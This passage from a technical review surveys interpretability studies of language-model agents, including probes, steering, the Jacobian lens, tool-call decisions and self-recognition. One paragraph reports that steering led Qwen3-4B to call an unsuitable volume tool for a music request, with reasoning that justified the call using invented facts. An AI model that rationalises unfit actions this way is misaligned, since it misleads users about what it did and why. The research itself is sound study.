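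Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation, removing semantic features one at a time, each on the text that activated it most. They compared each effect with that of removing a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same position. Depending on the layer, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing the comparison feature changed it by at most 0.13. Removing a query specialist changed attention at its position more than removing its comparison feature did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, the factor was 9 to 37.

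These ablations test only what a feature adds to the network. Testing what activates it would require changing the input tokens and measuring the feature's response. Comparing encoder vectors with token embeddings becomes less informative in later layers, where the residual stream no longer looks much like the embedding of the current token. A feature in a late layer could respond to a specific observation even if this comparison finds no coherent set of input tokens.

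Attention features do not form a separate class either. Liu and Deng measured attention roles in all features, semantic or not, and found that the groups overlapped substantially. In most layers of Gemma, semantic features took less part in attention than the others. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognised input tokens could take more part in it.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores all the layers between a feature and the output, which makes it unreliable in early layers. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces those layers with an estimate of their average effect. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The estimate is

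$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all later or equal positions $t'$. Each entry of this matrix gives the average change in one number of the final layer for a small change in one number of layer $\ell$. The researchers then convert an activation into a ranked list of tokens with $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t}))$. The tokens at the top are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

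Averaging over contexts removes effects that depend on the context. A version of the lens for the cue-and-button agent would average the derivative of the log-odds $\lambda$ with respect to each unit. A unit that prepares a right press might have a derivative of 2 under both borders, which averages to 2. A unit that stores the cue would have a derivative of 2 under a blue border and −2 under a red one, which average to 0, so the lens would miss it even though the agent uses it on every trial.

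#### Early, middle and late layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". In roughly the first 38% of the layers, the lens gave mostly noise. From there to about 92% depth, it showed concepts that persisted across neighbouring tokens and often appeared in neither the input nor the next output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, it showed "spider". In the last few layers, it instead showed the token the model was about to produce.

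The switch in the last layers is partly due to the method, since few layers remain between the activation and the output. The evidence for the name "sensory" is weaker. A lens that measures effects on output can't show that early layers encode the input, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail to detect content in those layers.

They addressed this with an experiment that resembles the input test. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

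#### Readable but unused

For the output test, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts. If the columns of $V$ are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the amounts of the two in the activation. The edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c),$$

which leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. After this swap the model answered "6" instead of "8". In 50 similar questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

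One activation can have different causal roles in different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the lens showed the language about equally often in all these tasks, but the swap changed only the answers that named the language or reasoned from it. The same activation would belong in the "yes, yes" row of the table of outcomes for one task and the "yes, no" row for another, so a claim that an agent uses a unit should name the task.

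Explained variance is also a poor guide to how a representation is used. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept, the researchers found a direction for the concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they also held the lens part at its original value, so that later layers could not rebuild it from the remainder, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6%. Yet the lens part made up only 10–15% of the variance, so an encoding model would have assigned most of the importance to the remainder.

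#### Reservations

Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the work. In that theory, the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes through a shared workspace. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The lens found about 25 active concepts at a time, while human working memory holds three or four items, though they suspect that many of the 25 are different words for the same idea. They consider the evidence for sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace incomplete, even after the experiment with mixed countries. A transformer also lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain.

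They also point out that the lens directions are spread over the same units that carry everything else, so the model has no dedicated population of workspace units. An experimenter who ablated units one at a time would therefore have trouble finding the workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment that separates two roles within the workspace. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the implied country's direction in late workspace layers made the model less likely to produce the name under both instructions, as expected of a signal that prepares an output. Ablating it in early workspace layers left naming nearly intact, but when the model was told to name a different country, it failed to avoid the implied one about five times as often. Testing only naming would have led an experimenter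 to conclude that the early signal was unused.

Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Swaps also worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. This is weak evidence against the results on Claude, because GPT-2 is far smaller and the replication used at most 150 text sequences. Still, it suggests the lens may not work on every network.

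### Single neurons or features

Most work on language models tests features because many researchers believe that single neurons mix too many unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured performance $m$ as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and ablated components by setting them to their average values.

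Two numbers describe how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let $m(M)$ be the performance of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with every component ablated, $m(C)$ the performance with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\bar C)$ the performance with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

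A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Measuring both guards against the error that redundant units cause. In the earlier example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, a circuit that contained only $x_1$ would score 0.5 on both measures, which shows that something outside the circuit produces half of the effect. A circuit with both units would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

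Arora and colleagues found that around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the output of each block of neurons, where a matrix had already mixed the activations. Circuits in those mixed outputs needed about 100 times as many components. Arora and colleagues think the neurons do better because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful variables with single neurons.

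Units in many recurrent agents also have their own nonlinear function, so it makes sense to test them individually before searching for directions. The components of a transformer's residual stream don't, so a direction is the more natural object to test there. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, which no feature explains. The evidence from subject–verb agreement is limited, though, because the behaviour is simple and the test sentences followed fixed templates. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each neuron has a single meaning, since the same neuron may do something quite different in other text.

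## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text, and some of that text calls tools such as a calculator or a search engine. A program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. A user's question can serve as the cue, and a tool call as the button press. But the tests need adapting because a transformer computes across both layers and tokens, one action can take many tokens, and the model receives its own output as input in the same way as text from users and tools.

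### Token position and depth

In a recurrent agent, a delay is a number of steps. A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers, so each activation has both a token position $p$ and a layer $\ell$. Write $h_{\ell,p}$ for the residual stream at that point, $g_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds to it, and $L$ for the last layer. Then

$$h_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell-1,p} + g_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,p}), \qquad x_{p+1} \sim \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_{L,p})\big),$$

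where $x_{p+1}$ is the next token. Information can move to later positions and to higher layers, but never down. The output of layer 30 can influence layer 31 at the next position but not layer 10. The only way down is through the text, because each sampled token enters the first layer at the next position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this route carries at most about 17 bits per token.

At a single position, a language model can hold a record of the last token in one layer and prepare for the next token in another. The input and output scores and the Jacobian lens both suggested this division by depth. A timing test therefore has to compare positions within one layer, and the researcher has to repeat it for each layer.

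In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a choice between tools across layers and token positions. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's request, copied one component's output from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference between the two tools' scores this transferred. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the first layer's feed-forward output at the request tokens transferred 34% of the difference. At layer 23, copying the feed-forward output at those tokens transferred 1%, but copying the attention output at the last prompt token transferred 44%. Much of the information about the choice therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

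### One tool call as a trial

Suppose a user asks for 867 × 671 and the model has a calculator. The table divides an invented transcript into events.

| Positions | Text | Type of event | What activations can reflect for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Instructions and a description of the calculator | Observation | Which tools exist |
| 61–72 | The question | Observation | The numbers to multiply |
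| 73–75 | Markers that open the model's turn | None | A decision based on the whole prompt |
| 76–115 | Written reasoning | Output with no outside effect | Conclusions the model has put into words |
| 116 | A marker that opens a tool call | Action begins | A record that a call has started |
| 117–130 | The calculator's name and the two numbers | Action continues | A record of which call it is |
| 131–140 | The result, 581,757, and markers that reopen the model's turn | Observation | The result |
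| 141–150 | The answer | Action | A record of the answer |

Position 75 is the last one before the model writes anything. The model samples the opening marker of the call from the activations at position 115. Preparation for the call can therefore appear in any layer up to that position, and a record of the call can appear only from position 116. Positions 115 and 116 correspond to $h_{19}$ and $h_{20}$ in the cue-and-button task. At position 140, the activations can reflect both the call and its result.

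Here, the call starts 44 tokens after the question ends. This reaction delay varies with the length of the reasoning, so researchers can use the alignment tests without imposing a delay. If the model writes no reasoning, the call always starts four tokens after the question, and researchers can use only depth to distinguish units that encode observations from units that encode actions.

The model's reasoning is hard to classify as observation or action. It has no effect outside the model, but the model samples each token of it and then receives that token as input. If the model writes "I should use the calculator" at position 110, a probe at position 115 can predict the calculator call just by detecting those words. An encoding model should therefore include the reasoning so far as a past action.

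A tool call involves several choices: whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. Scoring only the first token of a tool's name can be misleading. Wu and colleagues changed activations at the last prompt token to make models pick a different tool. In lists of 150 tools, the models nearly always wrote the first token of the new tool's name, but wrote the full name correctly in only 20–25% of cases. Some models also adapted the arguments to the new tool. They did much the same when the researchers supplied the tool's name as text, so the arguments need not come from a plan that existed before the call.

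### Whether the model needs a tool and whether it calls one

Most studies that predict an agent's next action probe the activations at the last prompt token. Those activations depend only on the prompt, so any probe that predicts the action must be using some property of the prompt. This could be the model's leaning towards a tool call, or a feature such as the size of the numbers, which would predict a call even if the model had not begun to prepare one.

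In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 15 kinds of task, such as calculating, looking up facts and tracing code. They made each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. A linear probe on all layers at the last prompt token then predicted these labels for 2,250 new tasks. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, where AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't.

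This study labels each task by whether the model fails it without a tool, which often differed from whether the model chose to call one. When free to choose, the smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. The probe therefore predicts how hard a task is for the model. This is often clear from the prompt, since the hard tasks included arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented places. The AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each of the three difficulty levels, so the levels alone don't explain the probe's performance. But each level mixes all 15 kinds of task, so differences between those kinds might.

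Two controls would help here. One is a probe that receives only the task's text, encoded by a different network. The other uses tasks that one model completes and another fails. If a model's activations contain information about its own limits, a probe on them should predict that model's failures better than the other model's.

Sun and colleagues also used the probe to control the models. Depending on the probe's prediction, they started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Because the prediction reaches the model as text, the result can't show that the model uses the signal the probe found.

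#### Separate probes for the need and the call

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it called one. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with a search tool. A model counted as needing the tool if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without it. Depending on the model, tool use did not match need on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B used it needlessly on 15.0% and failed to use it when needed on 39.0%.

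These errors make the data unusually good for separating the two variables. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between need and call ranges from −0.07 to 0.23, depending on the model and dataset. This correlation inflates the variance of each estimated weight by a factor of at most about 1.06, compared with 5.3 for the 95% accurate agent in the cue-and-button task.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the query. The probe for the call worked well almost everywhere. The probe for the need worked well on arithmetic in most models but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a hard factual question often doesn't look hard the way a long sum does. The two probes' directions partly agreed in some middle layers but were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-70B, the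 cosine between them at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

Cheng and colleagues think this is why the models fail to act on what they represent. But two probes for nearly uncorrelated labels should point in different directions anyway, so the angle may just reflect the mismatch rather than cause it. Perpendicular probes can also have correlated readouts. The readouts of two probes $w_c$ and $w_a$ have covariance $w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and this can be large even if $w_c^\top w_a = 0$.

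Steering gives better evidence about the tool call. Cheng and colleagues corrected 94.5–100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66.2–99.1% on TruthfulQA by pushing activations along the call probe's direction. They chose the steering strength by trying several values and report no comparison with random directions. They did not steer along the need probe's direction because, they argue, a belief about need has no visible output. But they could have checked whether steering towards "tool needed" changed the model's calls. If it did not, that would be more direct evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than the angle between the probes.

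They also forced two models to follow the need probe, requiring a tool call when the probe predicted "needed" and blocking calls otherwise. The table compares the resulting mismatch with that of a model that never calls a tool. Its mismatch is the share of questions that need a tool, calculated here from the full datasets.

| Model and dataset | Normal behaviour | Never calling a tool | Following the probe |
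|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | about 14% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | about 26% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | about 41% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | about 28% | 15.9% |

The probe beats the fixed rule in every row, so it carries information about individual questions. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, simply removing the calculator could have produced most of the improvement.

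### Which tool the model picks

Testing which of many tools an agent will choose allows more controls than testing whether it will call a tool at all. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool, which gave one "tool vector" per tool. Matching a new request's activations to the closest tool vector usually identified the right tool, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. On a list of ten similar tools, the tool vectors identified the right one 43–77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% for the encoder. So the readout alone can't show whether the activations encode the coming action or the topic of the request.

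To separate the request's topic from the model's choice of tool, Wu and colleagues kept the request fixed and deleted the requested tool from the list. Three models each received 15 such requests and named another listed tool in 10, 12 and 13 of them. In these cases, last-layer activations from after the deletion predicted the replacement 6, 7 and 9 times, compared with 3, 3 and 1 times for activations from before it. Only one of the two predictions was correct in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the one from after the deletion. The topic had not changed, so it can't explain the difference.

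However, the tool list is also part of the prompt, so the activations may encode the best remaining tool for the request. That is a property of the prompt, like the product of cue and rule in the two-rule task. The best tool and the tool the model picks differ only when the model makes a mistake. On a standard benchmark, four models made between 13 and 61 wrong calls each. If the readout matched the tool the model wrongly called, and not the one it should have called, that would be good evidence for an action code.

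Another control resembles swapping the wiring of the buttons. Wu and colleagues took recorded conversations with an airline's booking system and replaced the tools' names with arbitrary tags, using two different assignments. Probes trained under one assignment worked about as well under the other. The probes must have identified each tool by its function, because its tag differed between the two assignments. All the tools concerned air travel, so the broad topic can't explain the result either.

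Wu and colleagues used steering to show at which layers a model turns its choice of tool into a name. They added the difference between two tool vectors at the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything. At the last layer, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of 210 pairs, depending on which of eight models they used. In the three models where they tried random directions, these switched at most three pairs. Because steering at the last layer might only raise the score of the target tool's name, they compared the steering direction with an "output direction", the difference between the unembedding weights of the two names' first tokens.

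In Gemma 3 4B, pushes before the middle layers had almost no effect. At layer 20, the steering direction switched 92 of 210 pairs and the output direction switched 22 of 198. At the last layer, the output direction switched more pairs than the steering direction, 136 compared with 119. After the part of the steering direction that lay along the output direction was removed, steering still switched 93 pairs at layer 20 but none at the last layer. The middle layers thus appear to represent the choice of tool separately from the name the model is about to write. This representation can be coarse, since steering failed between near-synonyms such as tools for sending an email and sending a message.

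### Decisions before the written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, researchers can test whether it decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks that mix requests the tools can handle with requests they can't. They replayed each recorded transcript and trained separate probes before the reasoning, at several points within it and at its end. The probes were trained to predict what the model did, which tests for a coming action more directly than predicting whether a tool is needed.

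Before the first word of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early predictions matched those at the end more than 80% of the time.

The model could still have had its decision when the drop occurred. The activations at that point have to support the next word of the reasoning, and a transformer can still retrieve the decision from earlier positions. Measuring positions as percentages also rescales every transcript to the same length, as a linear time warp would, so five per cent is 10 tokens into a 200-token reasoning but 50 tokens into a 1,000-token one. Counting positions in tokens from each end and sorting transcripts by length would show whether the drop is tied to the start of the reasoning or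 depends on its length.

The high early scores may again reflect the prompt. On one benchmark, the requests that called for no action came with unsuitable tools, and on the other, some requests came with no tools. A probe that only detected whether a suitable tool was available would predict most calls, even if the model had not yet decided. A good control would be to run the same prompt many times with random sampling. The activations before the reasoning are identical in every run, so any difference in the final action must arise later. If the model calls the tool in 99 of 100 runs, it was nearly certain to do so before the reasoning began. If it calls the tool in only 60, the decision was still largely unsettled, however well a probe does across prompts.

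Esakkiraja and colleagues tested causation by steering. They subtracted the average early activation on prompts without a call from the average on prompts with one, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. At the greatest strength they tried, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions on new prompts. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

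In one example, a user asked to hear a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning also noted that the tool did not fit the request, but then treated the volume control as a way to play the song, and the model set the volume to 100. When steering produced a new tool call, the reasoning usually justified it with invented facts or, as here, dismissed a mismatch on weak grounds.

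This shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision existed before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from early activations but applied it both to the prompt and throughout the model's output, including the moment of the call, so the steering could have had its entire effect at the end. Steering only at the last prompt token and then letting the model reason without steering would test their claim about timing directly.

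### Next moves in grid mazes

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the information about observations and actions in one agent's activations before and after reasoning. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw an entire grid maze as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal. The researchers recorded activations at a few tokens just before the reasoning and just before the first move.

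To test for observations, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to identify the contents of each grid square from the agent's activations. Its accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. To test for actions, they trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves. A one-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 45.5% of the time before the reasoning and 50.6% after it, while a two-layer decoder rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Random guessing gives 25%. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the two-layer decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the maze towards the next move.

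The score before the reasoning is weak evidence of a plan, because knowing where the agent and the goal are could account for part of it. The map probe could locate both to within about two squares, even in the largest grids. A decoder that knew only that the goal lay to the lower right would choose between "right" and "down", and in an open grid it would be correct about half the time. A decoder given only these positions would be a fairer baseline. The agent's mistakes are again the most informative cases, because the decoder can match either the best move or the move the agent made.

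Arghal and colleagues checked whether the decoder was solving the maze itself. If it were, larger decoders should do better, but a four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. This is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze, although a larger decoder may have overfitted the 3,000 training runs.

The 66.5% after reasoning is surprisingly low, because by then the agent gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The decoder must therefore be missing information that the network has. The agent may retrieve the move from its written reasoning only when it needs it, in which case the activations at the recorded tokens need not contain the move. Patching results fit this explanation. Replacing one layer's activations at the tokens where the map probe worked had no effect on the move. Patching affected the move only when applied to all layers at once, and only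 at the grid tokens or the token just before the move.

The study also used the decoded maps to examine the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been the real one. The agent may therefore have misread the maze and then acted sensibly. But many moves are optimal in almost any map, so this figure needs to be compared with the same figure for maps decoded from other mazes.

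### What can serve as an efference copy

A recurrent agent can receive its last action through a separate input, but a language model receives its own tokens in the same form as a user's or a tool's. Its activations depend only on the sequence of tokens, so if an experimenter inserts the token that the model would have sampled, every later activation is the same as if the model had sampled it. No unit can therefore hold an efference copy in the strict sense, which is a record that the model itself issued the token.

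The model can still infer that a piece of text is its own. A role label in the text marks each message as the model's, the user's or the system's, and the wording may fit the model's own predictions. An experimenter can separate these two cues by putting another model's text under the model's label, or the model's text under the user's.

| What a unit follows | Own text, model's label | Another model's text, model's label | Own text, user's label |
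|---|---|---|---|
| Role label | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Fit with the model's predictions | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Both together | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

#### Recognising its own wording

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) varied both who wrote a text and who the label said wrote it. They measured the entropy of a model's prediction for each next token, $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, which is low when the model is confident. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this held under every label, and the entropy gap between its own text and the other models' text was largest under its own label.

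Other models did not have their lowest entropy on Llama's answers, as they should have if those answers were simply more predictable. The base version of Llama, which was trained only to predict text, had almost the same entropy on the answers regardless of their author. In OLMo-3, a model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the base model also showed no difference in entropy between authors. The difference appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, but only under the assistant label. It spread to text without that label after a further stage that trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Across chat models, the difference was negligible at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

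Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, $S = -\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model had given to the token that came next. When a model samples its own text, $S$ equals the entropy $H$ on average. Text from another author tends to be more surprising, and greater surprise was followed by higher entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a representation of surprise in layer 21 of Llama's 80 layers, and steering towards higher surprise across the first half of the layers raised the entropy. Since information can't move from later layers to earlier ones, this representation can't be computed from the model's finished prediction for the token. The model must use an earlier draft of that prediction or recompute it.

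In animals, an efference copy lets the brain compare the expected result of a movement with the actual sensory input. The surprise signal makes a similar comparison, but it responds to any unexpected token, whoever wrote it. It would also be low for a passage the model had memorised.

A second experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey comes closer to an efference copy. They asked Llama to name a food of its choice and describe it, and sometimes began the answer for it with words such as "Haggis is". The model could often report afterwards that someone had started its answer. To find the source of this report, they replaced the activations stored at the tokens of the user's question with those from a question specifically about haggis. When the answer had been prefilled, this replacement lowered the probability that the model reported interference, which had ranged from 0.56 to 0.99, to below 0.01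 in four of five topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, the same replacement could make it report interference that had not happened.

The model therefore seems to form an intention while it reads the question and later compare that intention with the answer. The stored information is a plan for the action rather than a record of it. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model makes this comparison only when it has to report. The directions that encode surprise played no part in the comparison, which suggests recognition by confidence and recognition by report use different mechanisms.

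#### Marking a message as the model's own

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, changed only the label. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions and presented each as a message from the assistant, the user or the system. If $D_{XY}$ is the distance between the activations for one text under labels $X$ and $Y$, the ratio

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

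is small when the assistant version stands apart from the other two. By a criterion based on this ratio, 13 of 25 models marked messages under their own label. When the researchers asked who had written a message, seven models recognised those under their own label, and all seven were among the 13. The probability of this by chance is 0.004.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The rate at which the models claimed to have written the message fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The reverse edit made the models claim more of the user's messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. The edits also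 had the expected effects in a guessing game where the correct move depends on who wrote an earlier message but the model is never asked who wrote it. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read it.

The mark follows the role label, the first row of the table above. None of the models had written the texts, so the mark can't record an action the model took. Formatting can also contribute to the mark. In Qwen3.8-27B, the template adds an empty space for reasoning to the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers left this space out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it claimed those messages as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

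Neither study examined tool calls, and both list agents as an open case. In the calculator transcript, a unit that tracks the role label would become active when the model's turn opens, stay active through the call and switch off at the result. It could look like a record of the call even if it carried no information about which tool the model used. To test for an actual record, an experimenter could replay the transcript with a different tool name in the call and the same result, then compare the activations at position 140. A difference there would show that the network still carries information about the call after the result has arrived. If a call that the model would never have made produced the same difference as a plausible one, the unit would be recording the text of the call, regardless of who chose it.

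## Where the tests break down for deployed models

A researcher needs the model's weights and control over its inputs to replay a transcript with a different tool name. People judging a claim about a deployed model often have neither. The company that runs the model has both, but the model's live conversations rarely repeat, involve little randomness, and depend on its earlier actions.

### Access to activations

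Developers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini sell access but keep the weights, so outsiders can't read the hidden units' activations or run any of the tests on them. Testing an open model that behaves similarly is a poor substitute, because it may work differently inside. The dot-watching agents with and without recurrent units, for example, had similar accuracy and response times but seemed to reach their decisions in different ways.

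Even with open weights, the model a provider serves may differ from the published one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy by a coarse measure of tool-calling behaviour. The paper proposes a check that uses only the provider's output. The verifier runs a trusted copy on the same text with the same random seed, and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. With 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly detects a provider that has rounded the weights to four bits. It makes sense to run such a check before applying results about the published model to the served one.

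Companies face a milder version of the access problem. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), the serving program vLLM does not let users read or change important internal states, although a plug-in can save selected ones. When Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues trained probes to detect faulty tool calls in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), they could get only the last layer's activations from vLLM, so they recomputed the activations of every fifth layer from the recorded text. The probes worked best in the middle to late layers. Using only the last layer would also bias a comparison of observations and actions towards actions, because that layer mostly represents the next token.

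### Conversations that don't repeat

Alignment tests average over many similar trials. In live use, two tool calls rarely follow the same request, so the analyst has to pool calls from different conversations. A probe can then score well just by detecting the kind of request.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) measured how much this matters. Two models each wrote ten programs per problem, and linear probes used the models' activations to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The table gives the probes' AUROC, first over all programs and then only between programs for the same problem.

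| Model | Where the probe read the activations | All programs | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the problem | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the problem | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the program | 0.864 | 0.781 |

At the end of the problem, the model hasn't started writing, so its activations can't distinguish the programs it will write, and the last column is close to 0.5. The 0.891 must come from recognising which problems the model tends to solve. For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the finished program added almost nothing to the pooled score. An analyst with ordinary logs would see only that score, and might conclude that the probe assesses the program (the model's action) when it mostly assesses the problem (an observation).

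A company can create the missing repetitions by having an offline copy of the model answer each logged prompt many times. Without these repetitions, the analyst should at least treat each conversation as one data point, because activations within a long conversation can drift together.

### Little independent variation

Many agents respond to a given request in nearly the same way every time, so the logs contain few cases in which the observation and the action disagree. Tiny rounding differences add a little variation, because they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such near-ties are common in reasoning models. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token,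 and produced 80 different outputs.

These accidents resemble the experiments that sample several actions from the same state, since the prompt is identical and the action differs. But they happen mainly when the model assigns similar probabilities to several actions, so they provide little evidence about units involved in confident decisions.

The timing of events is even more rigid, because software fixes the order of turns. The model replies after the user's message, and a tool's result comes straight after the call. A unit that becomes active at the end of every call could be recording the call or responding to the first token of the result. Calls that time out or that the user cancels can help distinguish the two, but they are rare and often have unusual causes.

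Written reasoning makes the delay between request and call vary, but harder requests tend to have longer delays, as in the dot-watching task. To separate delay from difficulty, the company can start the model's reply with neutral text of random length in an offline copy. But that text is a new observation, and the model may never see anything like it in live use.

### Actions that shape the next observation

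In the cue-and-button task, the experimenter decides which cue appears, but a deployed agent partly determines its own observations. Its search queries affect the results it gets, and its replies affect what the user writes next.

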